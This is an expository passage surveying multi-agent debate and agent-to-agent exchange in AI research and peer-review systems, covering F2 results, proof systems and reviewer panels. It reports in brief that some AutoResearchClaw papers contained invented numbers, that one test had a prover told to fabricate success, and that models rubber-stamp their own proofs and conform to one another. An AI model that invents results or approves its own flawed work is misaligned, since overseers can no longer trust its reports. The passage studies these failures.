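Some disagreements have a simple test. One of Jiang and colleagues' examples asks which intermediate result leads to 24 using the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7 exactly once each. In a standard debate, Claude defended 3/7 and gave the expression (3 + 3/7) × 7. GPT-4o defended 6 for five rounds without producing an expression that used 6 and all four numbers. Asking each side for a complete expression is enough to show that only Claude has one.

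*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* describes a collaborative protocol that asks for such tests explicitly. Two agents work on a task in which they have to decide whether a model's response contains an error. If they disagree, each defends its position but also follows these instructions:

- Name two to four tests that could settle the question, and apply each test to both sides.
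- Support claims with quotations from the task, which a program checks for an exact match.
- Accept the opponent's strongest correct point or explain its limits.
- Identify a possible weakness in one's own argument and state a level of confidence.

The researchers compared this protocol with competitive debate, in which agents try to convince a judge, and consensus-seeking debate, in which they try to agree. They used 420 GPT-4 responses to three kinds of task: writing mathematics problems, checking facts and deciding whether questions were answerable. About 62% of the responses contained errors.

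The table shows F2 scores averaged over ten runs. The first model in each pair also acted as the judge where the protocol needed one. F2 equals 5PR / (4P + R), where P is the share of reported errors that were real and R is the share of real errors that the system reported. F2 gives more weight to R than to P.

| Agents | Better agent alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
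| GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Collaborative debate scored far higher than competitive debate, but only 0.6 to 2.6 points higher than consensus-seeking debate. It beat the better single agent by 2.1 to 2.6 points in three of the four pairs and scored about 1.5 points lower in the fourth. It also beat voting among repeated answers when the two methods used similar numbers of tokens.

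However, these scores are poor evidence that the agents found good tests, because F2 strongly rewards reporting errors. An agent that said every response contained an error would average 89.2, higher than every score in the table. In a separate single run on the mathematics task, the collaborative protocol's scores imply that GPT-4o-mini and Llama reported errors in about 135 of the 140 responses. They caught every real error, but only 64% of their reports were right, compared with the 62% they would have gotten by reporting an error every time.

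On fact-checking, the same pair's error reports were right 62.5% of the time. Reporting an error in every response would have been right slightly more often, because 62.9% of the responses contained one. The exchange had made the agents more likely to report an error without making their reports more reliable. The results were similar on F1, which weights precision and recall equally. Collaborative debate averaged between 73.9 and 78.0 across six pairs, while reporting an error every time would give 76.8.

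The paper's theoretical argument for collaboration proves that competitive debate isn't guaranteed to improve on the judge's initial information, because the debaters may settle into sending useless messages. But the argument compares the worst possible outcome of competitive debate with the best possible outcomes of the other two protocols, so it doesn't establish that collaboration will usually work better.

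The study also doesn't isolate the effect of asking for tests. Removing the quotation check, confidence statements and self-criticism lowered the average F2 only from 86.2 to 85.6 in one run, but the researchers kept the tests. Using different models seems to matter more than these three instructions. Two copies of GPT-4o-mini scored 80.9 with the collaborative protocol, slightly below the 82.2 that one copy scored alone.

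### A worked exchange

These ideas could work together in the slow database example. Suppose the order search takes four seconds. In the blind round, Agent A says that the search has no index and has to read the whole table. Agent B says that writes are blocking the search. The program saves a copy of each answer before the agents see each other's.

**Clarifying the claim.** "Blocking" could mean that the writes hold locks the search needs, or that they keep the disk busy. Agent A asks the saved copy of Agent B which meaning it intended. The copy answers that it meant locks, so Agent B can't later count a busy disk as support for its original explanation.

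Two agents question each other's assumptions. Agent A asks whether the database lets a search read the old version of a locked row, and Agent B checks the settings and finds that it doesn't. Agent B asks how the search could have been fast without an index, and Agent A finds that the table has grown from 100,000 rows to five million.

**Finding the crux.** The agents now agree that the index is missing and that locks can delay the search. They still disagree about how much of the four seconds the search spends waiting for locks. They consider three tests.

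| Test | If Agent A is right | If Agent B is right | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure processor time | High if the table is in memory, but possibly low if the search reads it from disk | Low | A low result could support either explanation |
| Stop the writes | The search stays slow | The search becomes fast | Interrupts the shop and also frees the disk |
| Measure time spent waiting for locks | Less than one second | More than three seconds | Needs several searches, because the writes vary |

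The agents choose to measure lock waits during the next 20 slow searches. They agree in advance that an average wait between one and three seconds would mean that both causes matter.

Suppose the average is 3.4 seconds. Agent A should now accept that locks account for most of the delay, since the measurement supports this independently of Agent B's opinion. But Agent A's proposed index might still be the best fix. Without an index, the search has to read every row, so it can end up waiting for a locked row from an unrelated order. An index would let it skip most of those rows. The agents could test this by adding the index to a copy of the database and running the same searches and writes.

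### Whether agents find the weakest assumption

No published study appears to measure directly whether agents in an exchange identify the weakest assumption. Most experiments measure whether the final answer is right, but an agent can reach the right answer after criticising the wrong step, or find the faulty step and still choose a wrong answer.

The closest evidence comes from the study of collaborative debate. The researchers checked whether a debate between Llama-3.1-70B and DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the errors that people had marked in mathematics problems written by GPT-4. The debate identified 44% of errors in number format, compared with 38% for DeepSeek-R1 alone, and 29% of errors involving missing content, compared with 14%. It did no better than DeepSeek-R1 in the other three categories. These improvements may represent only a few errors, and the faults tested were in finished responses,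 where they may be easier to identify than an assumption behind a diagnosis.

In one prompt, Reber and colleagues ask a model to write an imaginary debate between two forecasters who disagree. The forecasters become more specific over three or four exchanges, and the model then turns each point of dispute into a neutral question with two contradictory answers. This can show where the forecasts differ, but not which forecaster's premise is wrong.

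Even a correctly identified crux may not be the weakest assumption, because both agents may share a worse one. In the database example, Agents A and B both assume that the database causes the delay. If the shop's own program causes it, comparing their explanations won't reveal the mistake. They would need to compare the time the database records with the time the customer waits.

A direct experiment could start with two solutions to the same problem, one of which contains a known faulty assumption. The agents would name the weakest assumption before and after reading each other's work, and a control without peers would show how often agents find the faulty assumption just by looking again. Another control would give both solutions to a single agent, to test whether agents need to question each other or only to see a second solution. Jiang and colleagues' advisers already list their disagreements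 and say who has the stronger argument on each, so researchers could begin by checking those lists against the known errors.

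## Exchanges in research and review systems

Most of the experiments so far used questions with short, known answers. In research, a route can be a whole strategy for a proof or an experiment, and the answer may be unknown. Several research systems from 2026 let agents share their work, but the systems differ in when agents share it, what they pass on and how the result is checked.

### Separate groups, then shared results

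The largest example concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of seven famous questions in mathematics, asks whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how agents running an unreleased model proved that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The work went as follows:

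1. OpenAI divided the agents into groups whose members could send each other messages.
2. It asked some groups to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. It also encouraged the groups to try different approaches.
3. After some time, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to consolidate the most useful insights from each group, and wrote new prompts based on them.
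4. A group of about 10,000 agents that had received such guidance found the solution, 88 hours after the first agents started.
5. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

People also helped decide what to share. In *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* (2026), Metz quotes the OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts, who compared the team's role to "a bumble bee cross-pollinating across different groups".

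The groups were kept apart, so those trying to prove smoothness couldn't talk the others out of looking for a breakdown. The agents had assigned sides, as in judged debate, but no group had to refute another. They also seem to have spent much more effort on their own work than on conversation, since they wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages, or roughly one message for every 48,000 tokens.

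Because Lean checked the proofs, a single correct proof from any group was enough, whereas a vote needs most agents to be right. Lean would reject a false proof no matter how many agents agreed on it. The main danger of conformity in such a system is that agents abandon a promising route too early.

The proof shows that separate groups that later share results can solve a very hard problem, but OpenAI describes no comparison run that would show whether the separation helped. Several other things also changed along the way. A smaller team of nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them that solution, and switched to a further trained version of the model. The separation was also partial, since the winning group's roughly 10,000 members were in contact with one another.

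A fair comparison would give every group the same model, starting material and number of tokens. Some groups would share from the beginning, some after a delay and some never. Because a run takes 130 billion tokens, researchers would probably have to use easier problems.

### Keeping objections with proposals

When a system combines ideas from several routes, it can lose the reasons for doubting them. *STELLAR COLOSSEUM* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for mathematical research that keeps each proposal together with the objections to it.

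Colosseum starts with many separate strategies for a proof. Each strategy must include its central mechanism, the lemmas (intermediate results) it needs, the step likely to cause the most trouble, and a test that could prove it wrong. Reviewing agents then look for counterexamples, circular reasoning, missing assumptions and misused theorems, and their reports stay attached to the strategy. A report of no faults doesn't count as proof that the strategy is sound, because the reviewer's tests may have been weak.

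The system then combines the strategies in stages, starting with 32 in its benchmark tests. Sixteen agents each read five randomly chosen strategies, along with the reports on them, and wrote a combined version. Eight agents did the same with those sixteen versions, five agents did the same with the resulting eight, and one agent combined the last five. The agents can merge ideas, repair a flaw or keep competing approaches side by side, but they don't vote.

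In the final review of a finished proof, one concrete fatal error is enough to reject the proof, however many reviewers approve it. In Shu's panels of code judges, by contrast, a test result that replaced one of seven votes could change only the closest decisions.

Random selection can still lose an unusual idea. Each of the sixteen agents misses a given strategy with probability 27/32, so an idea that appears in only one strategy has a (27/32)¹⁶ chance, or about 7%, of going unread. An idea that appears in ten strategies will almost certainly survive this stage. Lin and colleagues also worry that many variants of one idea can crowd out a different one. They suggest sorting strategies by their central mechanism and developing each cluster separately before comparing them, much as OpenAI kept its groups apart. Their early trials were promising but not systematic.

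Lin and colleagues tested Colosseum on TCS-Bench, a set of 300 theorems from recent papers in theoretical computer science. An automated grader compared each proof with the published one.

| Method | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked directly | 30.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Pro, asked directly | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, working through Colosseum | 54.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, working through Colosseum | 55.0% |
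| Choice between the two Colosseum proofs, based on critiques | 71.0% |
| Perfect choice between the two Colosseum proofs | 77.3% |

Colosseum did much better than Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, but it also used much more computation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the objections. A stronger model without Colosseum did better than either single run.

The rise from 55% to 71% is easier to interpret. The two runs were separate, and then Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote eight critiques of the proof from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The system submitted that proof if Flash marked it correct in at least five critiques, and otherwise submitted the proof from the Flash run. The percentages imply that both runs proved 95 of the theorems and that exactly one run proved another 137. The critiques led to the right choice on 118 of those 137, or 86%.

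Choosing with Gemini 3.1 Pro's internal verifier instead gave 64.7%, which corresponds to the right choice on about 99 of the 137. A critic from another model did better than one from the model that wrote the proof, although the number of critiques and the abilities of the two models may also have mattered. Neither run had to read the other's proof or change its own, so the system could use their different strengths without the risk of one conforming to the other.

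Lin and colleagues also tested Colosseum on 222 programming problems. It solved 213 without running its programs and 218 when it could run them and use the results to correct them. Running the programs supplied new evidence, but there was little room for improvement because only nine problems had been left unsolved without it.

### Checkers without the prover's history

*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that a model tends to accept its own proof when it checks the proof in the session where it wrote it. The system therefore shows the verifier only the problem and the finished proof, without the prover's private reasoning or failed attempts.

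A fresh session wasn't enough. In early versions, the same model checked its proofs in a separate session and still missed subtle errors, which An and colleagues attribute to shared habits of reasoning. Verifiers also overlooked problems when they had to check everything at once. An and colleagues therefore divided the work into two stages:

- **Structure.** A verifier compares the theorem word for word with the original problem, because provers sometimes proved an easier statement. It also looks for gaps and checks that cited theorems exist and say what the proof needs.
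- **Detail.** Another verifier goes through the argument step by step.

The system can also use up to three different models to write proofs and up to three to check them.

On harder problems, an agent first writes a plan for the proof. If the proof fails, another agent decides whether to repair the proof, revise the plan or start again with a new approach. This decision separates an error in one step from a flaw in the whole approach. In peer debate, an agent that finds an error in its work may switch to a peer's answer, even if its approach needed only a small correction.

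Seven experts supplied 18 research projects with no known solution, and QED solved five without human guidance during the runs. In tests with GPT-5.5 as both prover and verifier, the verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and the experts agreed with all 17 decisions. This suggests that careful, divided checking can make up for some of the weakness of using one model for both jobs. But the sample is small: even if 16% of the proofs the verifier accepts were wrong, 17 accepted proofs would all be correct about one time in twenty. The tests also don't show how many of the other 197 proofs were correct.

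Lin and colleagues briefly describe Momus, a system that applies the idea of a fresh start to a single disputed claim. When a proof attempt stalls, Momus extracts the key conjecture behind the attempt and has new agents try to prove the conjecture and its negation. The aim is to make progress when the agent solving the problem and the agent grading it are stuck in the same way of thinking.

This turns a crux into something close to a separating test. A valid proof of the conjecture supports the route, and a valid proof of the negation rules out any route that needs the conjecture. The new agents don't know how much work depends on the answer, so they have less reason to favour one side. But they may fail to prove either statement, and copies of one model may all overlook the same counterexample. Lin and colleagues report no results for Momus.

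Using several models as checkers can block mistakes, but it can also fail in less obvious ways. In *VIVA LA VIDA*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) ran a proof system three times on an open problem about error-correcting codes, with a different model writing the proofs each time, and analysed 51,754 recorded observations. The problem is to find what share of a two-way conversation an adversary can erase before one party can no longer recover the other's message.

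Twelve attempts produced a claimed solution to the problem. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed each one. The system would accept a proof only if all three models approved it, and it accepted none. Gemini approved three proofs that GPT rejected, so a system with Gemini as its only verifier would have accepted those three proofs.

Xu and colleagues see this as evidence for using different models, but they had no control in which one model reviewed each proof twice. A second Gemini review might also have blocked some of the approvals. Gemini had written ten of the twelve attempts, so it approved at least one of its own. No expert examined the three disputed proofs.

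The lack of approvals had another cause. In ten of the twelve cases, the Claude verifier returned an error or a response that the program couldn't read. The program recorded each of these as a refusal to approve, so the proof couldn't be accepted whatever the other two models concluded. The logs looked the same as if all three models had rejected the proof. A system that treats disagreement as a warning therefore has to distinguish objections from missing answers.

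### What agents leave for one another

Agents can also exchange work through a shared memory. In Xu and colleagues' system, one agent extracts lemmas from each proof attempt and each review, and later provers can search the collection. The extractor accepts only statements that the attempt or review both makes and proves. This rule works reasonably well for proofs, but a criticism can lose its meaning when extracted this way.

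For example, one attempt gave p = 5/8 as the result of a calculation. A reviewer pointed out that solving p = 1/2 − p/8 gives p = 4/9. The correction is right, but it was made to rebut the attempt, and the equation may have no role in a correct solution. The system still stored the correction as a lemma. A later prover would find it presented as an established result, with no sign that it came from a rebuttal.

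Of the 93 lemmas that the system added during the three runs, 24 came from reviews of rejected attempts. This 26% is not an error rate, because some of the 24 were true but trivial, and the other 69 came from proof attempts that the system hadn't accepted either. The problem specific to the 24 was that the system had dropped the criticism that gave them their meaning.

The lemmas also reached other runs. The agent that searched the collection cited at least one of them in 174 of its 1,469 answers. Of those 174 answers, 168 went to the GPT run, which had never produced an attempt for the verifiers to review, so its provers were reading lemmas that came out of criticism of other models' work. Xu and colleagues didn't test whether this misled any prover, which would require a run without those lemmas.

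The extractor screened proofs much more strictly than criticism. Its designers had guarded against bad proofs, but not against good criticism being taken out of context. The collection included eight attempts from a test in which the researchers had told the prover to invent an argument and claim success. The extractor took an average of 0.25 lemmas per invented attempt, compared with 3.82 per genuine attempt.

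Colosseum's shared memory has a separate category for failed approaches. Each entry records where an approach failed and under what conditions a variant might still work, so later agents can avoid the same mistake without dismissing all related approaches. Xu and colleagues similarly propose labeling each lemma from a review with the argument it helped to refute. A summary of useful results, such as the insights OpenAI passed between its groups, can easily leave out the assumptions behind those results.

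### Debate over hypotheses and experiments

Outside mathematics, a system usually can't check its conclusions with a proof. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes a research idea, runs experiments and writes a paper. The system holds two debates, each with three agents in assigned roles and a fourth that combines their views.

Before the experiments, an "innovator" proposes ambitious hypotheses, a "pragmatist" asks whether they are feasible, and a "contrarian" looks for weaknesses and other explanations. A fourth agent turns the discussion into two to four hypotheses, each with a way to test it. After the experiments, an "optimist" points out strong findings, a "skeptic" questions their statistical significance, and a "methodologist" checks whether others could reproduce them. A final agent separates supported claims from unsupported ones.

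Liu, Qiu and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time to measure what each contributes. They ran each version three times on ten machine-learning topics and kept the best paper for each topic.

| Version | Topics with a finished paper | Average quality (out of 10) | Papers scoring at least 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 | 5.62 | 3 |
| No debate | 10 | 4.25 | 1 |
| No repair of failed experiments | 6 | 4.83 | 1 |
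| No check on reported numbers | 10 | 5.48 | 5 |

Removing debate lowered quality more than any other single change, and the difference was statistically significant. This is some of the most direct evidence that debate helps in a working research system. But the experiment removed both debates at once, along with the extra thinking they involve. A single agent that answered the same questions about feasibility, weaknesses and reproducibility might have produced much of the gain. The full system's average also depends heavily on a few papers. Seven of the ten scored below 5, so the other three must have averaged more than 7.

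The quality scores are an imperfect guide. Without the check on reported numbers, five papers scored at least 5, more than with it, but three of the five contained numbers that no experiment had produced. If papers with invented results can score well, a debate may also raise a paper's score by making it more convincing rather than more accurate.

On one topic, the debates failed to prevent a mistake. The system had to compare ways of using a small sample to estimate how well a model will perform on new data. In a fully automatic run, all eight methods showed zero bias, so the experiment could not distinguish between them. The system wrote a paper anyway, and its check on numbers found nothing wrong because the experiment had produced those zeros. In another run, a person asked the system to confirm that the methods gave different results, and the final paper contained a usable comparison.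 Liu, Qiu and colleagues credit the contrarian with helping to flag the faulty design, but the automatic run had the same debate stages.

### AI reviewers that read one another's reviews

In peer review, several experts assess a paper separately and then exchange views before it is published. Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes*, tested how well AI models can take over this process. They used up to eight models from different families and 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. The models first reviewed the papers separately, then went through the later stages of a conference, which include the authors' response, a discussion among the reviewers and a final decision.

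Each model's scores agreed with those of human reviewers about as closely as human reviewers agreed with one another. But eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because the models' errors were two to four times as correlated as human reviewers' errors. Even combined, the eight reviews missed between 33% and 47% of the weaknesses that people had raised.

The exchange did not correct these shared errors. After the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings, according to The Cat Anomaly's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), a news report on the study.

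The errors also carried over to the final decision. Nine AI decision-makers read either the AI reviews or the original human ones. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read the AI reviews and on 5.8% when they read the human reviews. Some of this difference is expected because the conference based its decisions on the human reviews. The conference may also have been wrong about some of these papers.

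The rest of the study has the same problem, since it measures the models against human opinion. Its main count of missed weaknesses gives the models no credit for valid problems that only they noticed. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, report that AI reviews of journal articles were better, on every measure they could construct, than reviews by well-paid human experts. So when a model disagrees with the human rating, the model's judgment may be better. Even so, eight similar reviews are less informative than eight independent ones.

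*Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compares human and AI reviews from a 2026 machine-learning conference and finds that the AI reviewers agreed too much, both about individual papers and across different ones. It also reports that AI reviewers could give a paper significantly higher scores after a language model rewrote it. If all the reviewers favour the same style of writing, a discussion among them is unlikely to expose that bias.

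Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including a more varied set of models, instructions that discouraged conformity, and prompts that pointed out weaknesses the reviewers had missed. None made the reviewers' judgments independent again while also improving the panel's scores. The researchers consider AI reviews useful for finding possible problems in a paper, but advise against letting a panel of models score papers from start to finish without a person involved.
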